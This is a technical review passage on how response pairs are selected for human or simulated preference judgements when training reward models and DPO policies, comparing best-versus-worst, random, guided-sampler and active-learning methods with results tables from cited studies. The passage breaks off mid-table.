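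The comparisons also become one-sided. At the average gap for a batch of 16, the best response beats the worst 97 per cent of the time, and the result carries about a ninth of the information of an even match. Larger differences in features can make up for this. The last column of the table shows the combined effect, the squared gap times p(1 − p), for a linear reward model in which a single feature accounts for all the differences in quality. By this measure, comparing the best and worst of a moderate batch is more informative than comparing a random pair, but comparing the best and worst of 200 is less informative than either.

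That calculation depends on the linear model being right. Suppose the best answers to the headache question list four warning signs and the worst list none. Comparing only those answers shows the total benefit of four signs, but not whether the first sign provides a quarter of it or nearly all of it. This matters because the policy will mostly write answers with one, two or three signs.

### When a reward model does the picking

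A developer needs fewer judgements if the judge compares only the two responses that the current reward model rates highest. Training then lowers the scores of overrated responses when they lose, but the judge never sees the underrated ones.

If the reward model's errors vary as much as true quality does, the top-scoring response of 16 is overrated by 1.25 standard deviations on average. For the same setting, the next table shows the chance that the judge sees an excellent response, one two standard deviations above the mean, under three rules, depending on where the reward model places it.

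| Estimated quality of the excellent response | Top two | Best and worst | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 67% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.006% | 12.5% |
| −1 | Almost never | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| −2 | Almost never | 29% | 12.5% |

Comparing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one therefore corrects only the most severe underratings. The judge fairly often sees a response that the reward model wrongly ranks last in the batch, but almost never sees one that the model wrongly ranks near the middle.

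Even when comparisons begin to correct a score that is too low, they may stop early. Suppose the reward model scores the questions-first response at −5, just below the misdiagnosis at −4, and gives the other answers their true rewards. The judge compares the questions-first response with the advice-with-warnings response and usually prefers questions-first, which raises its score. Once that score passes −4, the misdiagnosis becomes the lowest-scoring response in the batch, and the questions-first response is no longer compared, though its score is still almost 7 points too low. Verdicts on other responses with the same features might raise its score further, but the selection rule doesn't ensure this.

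When the reward model also supplies the label, a response it underrates enters the data as the loser, which reinforces the error instead of correcting it. *West-of-N* (2024) applies this kind of self-training to reward models, using the best and worst of N generated responses as synthetic preference pairs. The argument for this is that widely separated scores are usually in the right order. If the reward model's errors were as large as the true differences between responses, it would mislabel 25 per cent of random pairs but only about 1 per cent of best-against-worst pairs from a batch of 16. But these figures assume that errors are independent. If the reward model underrates every answer that begins with a question, it will repeat the same labelling error on prompt after prompt.

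One training method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) separates the two uses of a batch. The policy generates 16 responses, and a simulated human judge compares two chosen at random, so each response has a 1 in 8 chance of being judged, however low the learned reward model scores it. The method uses the reward model's highest and lowest scores only to choose responses for additional updates to the policy.

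Sending top-scoring responses to the judge helps policy training in one way, by correcting overrated responses first. These are the more urgent danger because reinforcement learning exploits them. The drawback appears more slowly, as training makes the policy produce underrated behaviour less and less often, until even a random choice from the batch would rarely include it.

### Which response to reject

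Most experiments on pairing rules train a policy directly with DPO, so they show which pairs improve a policy rather than which pairs make a reward model accurate.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, generated 200 responses per prompt and scored them with an existing reward model. They picked seven responses, which make 21 possible pairs: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. For each of four starting models, they trained a separate policy on each kind of pair, for a total of 84 policies. They repeated some of the tests with 400 responses per prompt. The table shows the 400-response results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the chosen response was always the highest-scoring one. The model scored 23.8 before training.

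| Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2.0 score, corrected for length |
|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| 1 standard deviation below the mean | 48.3 |
| At the mean | 48.2 |
| 1 standard deviation above the mean | 42.3 |
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 28.4 |

Best-against-worst became less effective when batches grew beyond 20 responses per prompt. The score rose from 45.2 with 5 responses to 46.9 with 20, then fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400, although training loss was lower with larger batches. Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to saturation and overfitting on outliers. The lowest-scoring response of several hundred may also be broken in a way the policy would rarely repeat, so learning to avoid it would teach the policy little.

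Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean. Their results support a looser rule, since rejected responses anywhere from there up to the mean scored within a point of each other. Their practical recipe pairs the best of all the responses with the worst of five random ones. This also fits the looser rule, because the worst of five lies on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. With this recipe, performance generally improved as the batch grew.

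Choosing the highest-scoring response may not be best either. When the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean, choosing a response two standard deviations above the mean gave 50.7, while choosing the highest-scoring response gave 49.1. Many overrated responses at the top of a very large batch could explain this, but a difference of 1.6 points in one model is weak evidence.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. When the best response was always the chosen one, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the rejected response varied. When the worst response was always the rejected one, improving the chosen response raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5.

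A better chosen response also widens the gap, so that comparison doesn't separate quality from contrast. Pan and colleagues therefore built further datasets to separate them. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical. They explain the result with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss, assuming that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently:

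trained policy ∝ reference model × (frequency among chosen / frequency among rejected)^(1/β),

where β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. Where chosen responses are rare, the ratio is usually small whichever poor responses fill the rejected side. Swapping one kind of poor response for another therefore often changes the trained policy little.

### The delta learning hypothesis

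Geng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve from pairs in which neither response is better than what it already writes, as long as one is better than the other in some informative way. Imitating the better response would not help, but the difference between the two shows the direction in which to improve.

They first tested this on a feature they could count, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response before training. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the number to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, while training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged from the original 5.9. The experiment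 supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that the model can go far beyond the preferred examples, because no response in the comparisons had more than three headings and nothing in the data indicated where to stop.

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues started with Tülu 3 before its preference training. They took the chosen responses from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, without using a judge to pick the better response. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the official Tülu 3 data. GPT-4o rated the larger model's response as better 80.5 per cent of the time.

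Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average quality gap between the paired responses grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen response still mattered when it came from a model much weaker than the one being trained, but raising it above the trained model's own level added little. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with either the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model did harm. In these two pairings, both responses were much better than the trained model's own, and training made the model less likely to produce either. The researchers suspect that it was learning to avoid good behaviour.

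Both studies started from the same Tülu 3 model, and both found that training on mediocre pairs helped and that widening an already large gap added little. They disagree about whether improving the chosen responses keeps helping once those responses are better than the trained model's own. The choice of tests may explain part of this, since Pan and colleagues measured the effect mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, where it was much larger than on their mathematics and knowledge tests. But Geng and colleagues' model trained on weak pairs also did well on AlpacaEval 2.0, scoring 36.1 against 32.8 for the one trained on the official data, so the choice of tests doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

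The hypothesis has influenced practice. Melikidze and colleagues note that the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, trained them on pairs of responses, one from a larger model and one from a smaller model. In their own tests, however, such pairs helped DPO but not reward models.

A likely reason is that the two models differ in many ways at once. In the version that Melikidze and colleagues tested, the chosen response always came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so accuracy, fluency and style changed together in nearly every pair. A reward model can fit such data by detecting which model wrote each response. That would not help it choose between two fluent answers to the headache question when only one mentions a stiff neck.

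## Random pairs drawn from a model

Random pairing ignores quality, so it avoids the blind spots of best-of-batch rules. But the pairs still depend on the sampler, the distribution that the responses come from. A developer might pick two answers at random from a pool written by thirty models, or have the current policy answer the same prompt twice. These methods can produce comparisons that cover very different behaviour.

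### What different samplers cover

Suppose one of thirty models begins half its answers to the headache prompt with questions, and the others never do. If each model adds one answer to the pool, about 333 of 10,000 random pairs will contain a questions-first answer. If the policy being trained writes such an answer once in 10,000 responses, 10,000 pairs of its own answers will contain about two such answers. But those pairs all show the policy's own behaviour, while much of the evidence from a pool is about how other models behave.

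Draws from a single policy also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours likely words. At temperature T, the model raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a policy opens 99 per cent of its answers with advice and 1 per cent with a question at a temperature of 1, the share of questions falls to 0.14 per cent at 0.7 and rises to 4.5 per cent at 1.5. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) reports that below some temperature, which varies by model, repeated responses are largely identical and cannot form preference pairs.

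For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators write a prompt and choose between responses from two variants of the model at varying temperatures. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and gathered new ones from the latest model before each round of tuning to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changed. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses a similar method, collecting five responses per prompt from four models at temperatures between 0.25 and 1.0.

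*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset now in wide use, draws its responses from a pool of 17 models. For each prompt, three to five people compared responses from two of the models, which produced 40,476 pairs. NVIDIA used these pairs, along with votes from Chatbot Arena and synthetic safety data, to train the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same data. The 17 models were popular in August 2024, so the pairs cannot show mistakes that only later policies make. During reinforcement learning, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares every pair of the policy's own responses to a prompt, but a reward model makes those comparisons, so they add no human evidence about new behaviour.

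The sampler may also affect the size of the learned reward gaps. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They attribute this to people judging near-copies on the few details that differ. If the factor multiplies the reward gap, a predicted win rate of 73 per cent becomes 80 per cent. Two answers from one policy are often near-copies too, so a reward model trained on such pairs might learn larger gaps than one trained on a mixed pool. However, the study compared different models, not repeated answers from the same one.

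### How rare behaviour stays unseen

If a policy shows some behaviour with probability q in each response, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random pairs is 1 − (1 − q)^(2n).

| Frequency of the behaviour | Expected examples in 10,000 pairs | Chance of at least one | Pairs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | Almost 100% | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 86% | 15,000 |
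| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 150,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 1.5 million |

Behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses will probably be absent from 10,000 pairs. If it does appear, it will usually be in only one pair, and one verdict is weak evidence of its value. Judges will almost never compare two examples of it, since the chance that both responses in a pair show it is 1 in 10 billion.

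It is also hard to interpret a behaviour's absence from a sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behaviour's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n responses almost always contains no examples of it, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Yet a model that answers a billion requests would produce a 1-in-100,000 behaviour about 10,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict such failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as developers test. A forecast can warn developers that a gap in the training data matters, but the reward model still needs judgements of examples of the behaviour.

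Policy training can also make rare behaviour common. With the usual penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the reference model, the policy that maximises the learned objective is

trained policy ∝ reference model × e^(score/β).

If β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates a rare kind of answer by 1 point relative to all others, the odds of that kind of answer are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times higher under the optimal policy than under the reference model. An answer that the reference model writes once in 100,000 responses would then make up 18 per cent of the optimal policy's output. Real training may stop well short of this optimum.

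Random pairs can miss rare good responses. Pan and colleagues prove, in a simplified analysis of DPO, that training does not raise the probability of an excellent response if the compared data never include it.

### One informative prompt among many

Choosing prompts at random can miss evidence in the same way. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem with N prompts, two possible answers to each, and a linear reward model with two weights. The same answer, A, is better on every prompt. The differences between A's features and the other answer's are as follows.

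- On N − 1 ordinary prompts, the difference is (1, 0).
- On one unusual prompt, it is (−1/2, √3/2).

The true weights are α × (1/2, √3/2), so A is better by α/2 points on both kinds of prompt. But comparisons on ordinary prompts depend only on the first weight. Suppose a developer draws T prompts at random, never draws the unusual one, and sees A win every time. If the overall size of the weights is capped at its true value, α, the best fit is (α, 0). These weights predict the right winner on every ordinary prompt, but they score A lower by α/2 on the unusual prompt. A policy that follows the reward model picks the worse answer there and loses α/2 points. More verdicts on ordinary prompts would not correct the error. Nor would a better rule for choosing pairs, because each prompt has only one pair.

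With 1,000 prompts and 500 draws, the developer misses the unusual prompt about 61 per cent of the time. The proof also requires every verdict to favour A. To make that likely, it sets α to 2 log(N − 1), which makes the gap 6.9 points for 1,000 prompts. All 500 verdicts still favour A only about 61 per cent of the time, so both conditions hold about 37 per cent of the time. With 50 draws, both hold 90 per cent of the time. Das and colleagues' claim that the failure has high probability therefore applies when there are far fewer draws than prompts.

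Requiring unanimous verdicts is only a minor limitation. Developers commonly add a small penalty on large weights. With that penalty, the second weight stays at zero whenever they miss the unusual prompt, because changing it would not help the model fit any verdict. The reward model then gets that prompt wrong even if some verdicts go against A, and even if the true gap is only 1 point.

A more important qualification is that Das and colleagues measure the loss on the worst prompt. A loss of 6.9 points on one prompt is only 0.007 points when averaged over all 1,000. That loss may be acceptable if the user wants a limerick, but not if the prompt is the only one in which a user describes symptoms of a stroke. In the example, no other prompt provides evidence about the second weight, whereas in a real dataset several prompts may share the missing feature. Das and colleagues' method avoids the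 failure by choosing the prompt and pair whose feature difference is least covered by past comparisons. They prove that its loss on the worst prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

### Samplers that compensate for saturation

Learning from randomly sampled pairs can also be slow, even when the samples cover every response. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as a response's score, where π is its probability under the current policy and π_ref its probability under the reference model. When the score gap between two responses is wrong, the size of the correction depends on p(1 − p), the slope of the win probability p as a function of the gap. Pairs with a wide gap get weak corrections because p is close to 0 or 1.

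Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, compensate by showing those pairs more often. For a reward gap of z, the necessary factor is

1 / [p(1 − p)] = 2 + e^z + e^(−z).

Shi and colleagues' reward-guided sampler mixes two kinds of pair. For some pairs it draws both responses uniformly, which gives the constant 2. For the others it draws one response in proportion to e^r and the other in proportion to e^(−r), where r is the reward, which gives the remaining terms. Because the true rewards are unknown, their policy-guided sampler replaces r with the policy's own score, drawing one response in proportion to (π/π_ref)^β and the other in proportion to (π_ref/π)^β.

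The table gives their upper bounds on the error in any reward gap.

| Sampler | Bound after T updates | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.588^T | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Reward-guided | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.0000000005 |
| Policy-guided | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.0000002 |

Shi and colleagues also give an example with three responses in which uniform sampling cannot achieve the faster kind of convergence. Their bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1, a separate parameter for each response, and exact gradients, as if every update used unlimited verdicts. Within that reward range, the factor varies only from 4 to 5.1, so the guided sampler shows the widest pair just 27 per cent more often than an evenly matched one. The speed-up depends on cancelling the slope almost exactly, which noisy verdicts prevent. With noise, Shi and colleagues prove that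 the guided samplers' error falls quickly to about 14 times the noise level, but they don't prove that uniform sampling does worse. The theory therefore concerns how fast an optimiser converges and doesn't establish how many human judgements a better sampler would save.

For language models, they draw both responses in some pairs from the current policy. In the other pairs, one response comes from a distribution proportional to π^(3/2) × π_ref^(−1/2) and the other from one proportional to π^(1/2) × π_ref^(1/2). They tested this mixture over three rounds of training on two sets of prompts, using an existing reward model both to judge the pairs and to evaluate the results. The table shows win rates against the reference model on test prompts.

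| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Shi and colleagues' mixture | 80.7% | 84.4% |

On Safe-RLHF, the mixture beat standard DPO, which draws both responses from the reference model, by 7.4 percentage points. Drawing both from the current policy beat standard DPO by 5.0 points. On Iterative-Prompt, the mixture's lead over the current policy was 0.9 points, less than its standard deviation of 1.7 across three runs. The judge gave each pair a graded preference, which carries more information than a single human choice.

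### PILAF

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive a similar sampler from a different goal. They want each DPO update to move the policy in the direction that most improves its true objective, which is the average true reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the reference model. Random pairs from the current policy do not achieve this, again because the slope p(1 − p) shrinks the influence of pairs with wide reward gaps.

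PILAF draws both responses from the current policy half the time. Otherwise, it draws one response from each of two variants:

π⁺ ∝ π × (π/π_ref)^β and π⁻ ∝ π × (π_ref/π)^β.

The variant π⁻ lies between the policy and the reference model, while π⁺ goes further in the direction that training has moved the policy. PILAF approximates both one word at a time by combining the two models' logits (their raw scores for each possible next word). It subtracts the reference model's logits from the policy's and multiplies the difference by β, then adds the result to the policy's logits for π⁺ or subtracts it from them for π⁻. Suppose there are two possible next words, and training has raised the probability of one of them from 10 to 40 per cent. With β at 0.1, that word has a probability of 44 per cent under π⁺ and 36 per cent under π⁻. These small shifts can add up over a long response.

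Feng and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version with exact mixing proportions and a weight for each prompt, the update points in the desired direction, apart from a second-order error. They also prove that with n comparisons and d parameters, the shortfall in the true objective eventually shrinks in proportion to d/n. Both results assume the Bradley–Terry model, and the second also assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the true rewards.

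Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with another 8-billion-parameter model as the judge. They collected either a large set of comparisons before a round of training (the iterative setting) or new comparisons at every step (the online setting). The best-and-worst method in the table picks from eight responses using the policy's own scores.

| Source of the pair | Iterative: reward | Iterative: divergence | Iterative: objective | Online: reward | Online: divergence | Online: objective |
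|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| Policy and reference model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

PILAF achieved the best objective value in both the iterative and online settings. In the iterative setting, it reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40 per cent less training. Its advantage over plain random pairs came mostly from staying closer to the reference model. In the online setting, higher reward accounts for only 0.08 of its 0.69-point lead. Each pair takes three generation passes on average instead of two, but the extra computation matters little if human labels are expensive. The experiments used no human judges, and they measured the quality of the trained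 policy rather than the accuracy of a separate reward model.

These samplers do little to reveal rare behaviour. If training has made an answer ten times rarer than it was in the reference model, PILAF's π⁻ raises its probability by a factor of only about 1.26 (10^0.1). Shi and colleagues' version, which uses square roots, raises it by a factor of about 3. An answer that occurs once in 100,000 responses would remain very rare under either method.

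### Mediocre answers and known probabilities

The main strength of random pairs is that they include comparisons between ordinary and poor answers. If quality follows a bell curve, both responses are below average in a quarter of random pairs. When a developer pairs the best of 16 responses with the worst, both are below average in only one of 65,536 batches. In the safety data for Llama 2, both responses were unsafe in 35 per cent of pairs. Labels on these pairs help a reward model learn which unsafe answers are worse, which is useful when a policy can't produce a safe one.

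The drawback is that many random pairs are close to ties. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7 per cent of test pairs they marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7 per cent of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure.

Random sampling also gives each pair a known chance of selection. This matters when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the judges' preferences, because the learned scores then depend on the sampler. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this dependence in identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that in effect scores a response by its average win rate against the sampler's responses. The gap between two scores therefore depends on which responses the sampler draws. Against plain advice, questions first wins 15 percentage points more often than advice with warnings,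 while against the misdiagnosis the difference is 0.16 points. Chen, He and colleagues prove that for some preferences with a consistent order, the choice of sampler can put the best response anywhere except last. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows a similar weakness in DPO. When the policy isn't flexible enough to fit the preferences, DPO can favour the wrong answer, depending on how often each pair appears, even with unlimited verdicts on every pair.

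Developers who know those frequencies can correct for them. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) divides each vote's loss by the probability of showing that pair of models, so that the fitted scores approximate those from comparing every pair equally often. Suppose a policy gives advice with warnings 70 per cent of the time, gives plain advice 20 per cent of the time and asks questions first 10 per cent of the time. Random draws then compare plain advice to advice with warnings seven times as often as they compare it to asking questions first. Developers can balance the two comparisons by giving each verdict on the rarer pair seven times the weight.

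The correction makes the estimates noisier. Of 10,000 random pairs from this policy, 4,600 compare different kinds of answer, but after weighting, those 4,600 are only about as informative as 2,500 evenly spread comparisons. Weighting by the probability of each exact response would add far more noise, because any particular long answer is extremely unlikely, so developers would have to group responses by model or by kind of behaviour. Weighting also can't make up for pairs that are never sampled.

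Filtering the pairs after annotation can undo both advantages of random pairs. Before training their reward models, Wang, Zeng and colleagues removed pairs whose average verdict was a tie and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. This probably reduced noise, but it also removed comparisons between answers of similar quality. Because the filter depends on the verdicts, the original sampling probabilities no longer describe the pairs used for training.

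## Selecting pairs for their expected information

When pairs are chosen at random, a reward model learns little from many of the comparisons, because the two answers are nearly identical or one is obviously better. Selecting pairs for their expected information is meant to avoid such comparisons, but it requires an estimate of what the reward model has not yet learned, and any error in that estimate affects which pairs the judge sees.

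### An early test on robots and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from judgements about pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted an ensemble of three reward models, each to a different random resample of the same comparisons. To select new pairs, they drew ten times as many candidates as they would show the judge, had each model predict which clip the judge would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation and said they would ideally choose pairs by the expected value of the information from each comparison.

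To see what each part of the method contributed, they removed the parts one at a time, using simulated judges who knew the true reward. They report that selecting pairs by disagreement led to worse performance on some tasks than selecting them at random.

The timing of the comparisons had a clearer effect. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and policies trained on it sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped because judges could see the policy's new behaviour.

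*LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from teachers with conflicting preferences, includes a similar test. Choosing the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates gave only a modest gain over choosing pairs at random. How much behaviour each query showed mattered more than which clips the method chose.

### Three measures and a worked example

Suppose member k of an ensemble scores answer A above answer B by gₖ points. Let ψ and V be the feature difference and the matrix of past comparisons from DEPO's exploration bonus. Three common measures of a pair's value are then

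score disagreement = the variance of gₖ across members,

choice variance = the variance of σ(gₖ) across members,

design measure = ψᵀV⁻¹ψ.

Score disagreement measures uncertainty about the difference between the two responses' scores, while choice variance measures uncertainty about the probability that one response is preferred to the other. The design measure does not depend on the scores. It is high when past comparisons rarely varied the features that differ between the two responses.

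The next table shows how three ensemble members might score four of the answers to the headache question.

| Answer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis | −3 | −6 | −9 | −4 |
| Refusal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Advice with warnings | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Questions first | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |

To keep the design measure simple, suppose each answer has one feature that the others lack, and each past comparison varied only one of these features. Judges have made 19 comparisons that varied the misdiagnosis feature, 4 that varied questions first, 2 that varied warnings and 1 that varied the refusal. If the constant part of V adds 1 to each count, a pair's design measure is the sum of 1/(count + 1) for its two answers.

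| Pair | Score disagreement | Choice variance | Design measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis, refusal | 6.0 | Below 0.0001 | 0.55 |
| Misdiagnosis, warnings | 6.0 | Below 0.0001 | 0.38 |
| Misdiagnosis, questions first | **13.5** | 0.0002 | 0.25 |
| Refusal, warnings | 0 | 0 | **0.83** |
| Refusal, questions first | 1.5 | 0.051 | 0.70 |
| Warnings, questions first | 1.5 | **0.067** | 0.53 |

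Each measure selects a different pair. Score disagreement selects the misdiagnosis and the answer that asks questions first, because the members' estimates of the score gap range from 3.5 to 12.5 points. But every member gives the answer that asks questions first at least a 97 per cent chance of winning, so the verdict will almost certainly match their predictions. Choice variance selects the two helpful answers, because the members predict different winners.

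The design measure selects the pair made up of the refusal and the advice with warnings. All three ensemble members score the refusal 1 point higher than the advice, although its true reward is 2 points lower. Because the members agree, both ensemble measures are zero for this pair, and only the count of past comparisons shows that judges have rarely compared refusals. The design measure would have selected the same pair even if the members had been right.

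When the members' predictions are close together, choice variance is roughly score disagreement multiplied by [p(1 − p)]², so it falls very quickly as comparisons become saturated. The exact expected information falls more slowly. It is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction),

where H is the entropy of a choice, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. This formula gives 0.21 bits for the two helpful answers and 0.015 bits for the misdiagnosis against questions first. The first pair is therefore about 14 times as informative, whereas its choice variance is about 350 times as high. Choice variance picks the right pair here, but it undervalues lopsided comparisons.

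Choice variance also distinguishes a pair the ensemble has too little data to predict from a pair that is truly tied. If every member predicts an even chance, the members agree and choice variance is zero. That is the right score, because another verdict would not settle anything. Uncertainty sampling, an older rule that selects the pair with the smallest estimated gap between its two responses, would keep choosing the tied pair.

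*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) estimates uncertainty without an ensemble. It uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how precisely the data determine the roughly 512 weights in the reward model's last layer. If H is now the matrix of that curvature, the variance of a score gap is ψᵀH⁻¹ψ. This is the same as the design measure, except that each past comparison is weighted by its p(1 − p). For a linear reward model, disagreement in a well-calibrated ensemble therefore measures nearly the same thing as an optimal design. The two differ in the example because the ensemble's three members are too few and share a mistake.

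Cercola and colleagues choose one answer as the likely best, then look for a rival that has both high choice variance and a good chance of winning. Giving these two aims equal weight worked best in 38 runs on a standard two-dimensional optimisation problem. This approach suits a search for the best answer, but it would rarely compare two poor answers.

### Optimal design and near-ties

A developer can also choose all the pairs before collecting any verdicts. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, start with a fixed pool of responses and decide what share of the comparisons each pair should receive. They choose the shares that minimize the largest design measure in the pool, so that no feature difference remains poorly tested. In one of their examples, the two best responses have similar features, so comparing them would reveal little, and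 it would be better to compare either one with a different kind of response.

Scheid and colleagues measure how much reward the final model loses on its worst prompt. They don't use the cumulative regret of dueling bandits, because asking a labeller to compare two bad responses harms nobody. With d features and T comparisons, they prove that this loss shrinks in proportion to d/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. The constants are too large for the theorem to help decide how many comparisons to collect. It requires at least d² comparisons, or about 17 million for 4,096 features, and at that point its upper bound on the loss is still above 30, even though no loss in their setting can exceed 2.

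The design spreads comparisons evenly over uncertainty, even where the winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that labels should go to pairs whose winner is still in doubt. Their simpler algorithm selects the pair with the highest value of

width of the confidence interval − |estimated gap|,

where the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. The value is positive only if the interval includes zero, meaning that either answer could be better. A pair with a wide interval can therefore have a low value if one answer is far ahead.

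Zhao and Jun analyse an example with d pairs, each testing a separate feature. The two responses differ by 1 point in every pair except one, where they differ by a small number ε. A design based only on uncertainty needs about d/ε² labels to identify every winner, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

They also prove a guarantee for a second, more elaborate algorithm and compare the guarantee's main term with a lower limit for any method. The main term can exceed that limit by a factor that grows with saturation. By their formula, the factor is about 19 when gaps reach 5 points and about 2,750 when they reach 10.

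In tests on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, scores learned from pairs chosen by the simpler algorithm predicted held-out preferences more accurately than scores learned from random pairs or from pairs chosen by four other rules. Zhao and Jun used fixed features from a 2-billion-parameter model and averaged the results over 50 runs. The algorithm also did better when the learned scores were used to pick the best of eight new responses, although some of the confidence intervals included no improvement.

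Choosing only near-ties can give poor results. In a synthetic test of the elaborate algorithm, 40 of 100 pairs had small gaps and varied the same feature. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on those pairs, left many of the other 60 poorly tested, and did significantly worse than every other rule, including random selection.

Zhao and Jun define success as naming the right winner in every pair. This requires ranking all the responses, not just finding the best one, but it does not require knowing how far apart they are. Once the misdiagnosis is clearly worse than the refusal, measuring whether it is 4 points worse or 10 does not help their algorithms meet this goal. The algorithms may also use most of their labels on a difference too small for a user to notice.

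### Selecting pairs for a language model

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested pair selection while keeping the language model fixed. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and a selection rule sent two of them to a simulated judge built on the larger Gemini Pro. An ensemble of ten small networks supplied the uncertainty estimates. To measure progress, the researchers had the learned reward model choose the best of 100 new responses and compared its choice with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

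Selecting by choice variance worked very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which concentrates on responses that might be the best. Dwaracherla and colleagues estimate that double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the performance that random selection reached with 30,000. They suggest that selecting by choice variance may waste queries on responses already known to be poor.

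Some of those queries may be worthwhile for a general reward model. The test measured only how well a reward model could find the best of 100 responses, so a model could score well without ranking the worst ones correctly. Double Thompson sampling also selected likely winners for training, the same kind of response the reward model had to choose in the test.

Asghari and colleagues later compared four methods in experiments that updated the language model as well. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison for each. A simulated judge built on Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the preferred response in each comparison.

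| Method | Source of the responses | When the policy changes | Pair that the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | After all the comparisons | Random |
| Periodic | Latest retrained policy | After every 25,600 comparisons | Random |
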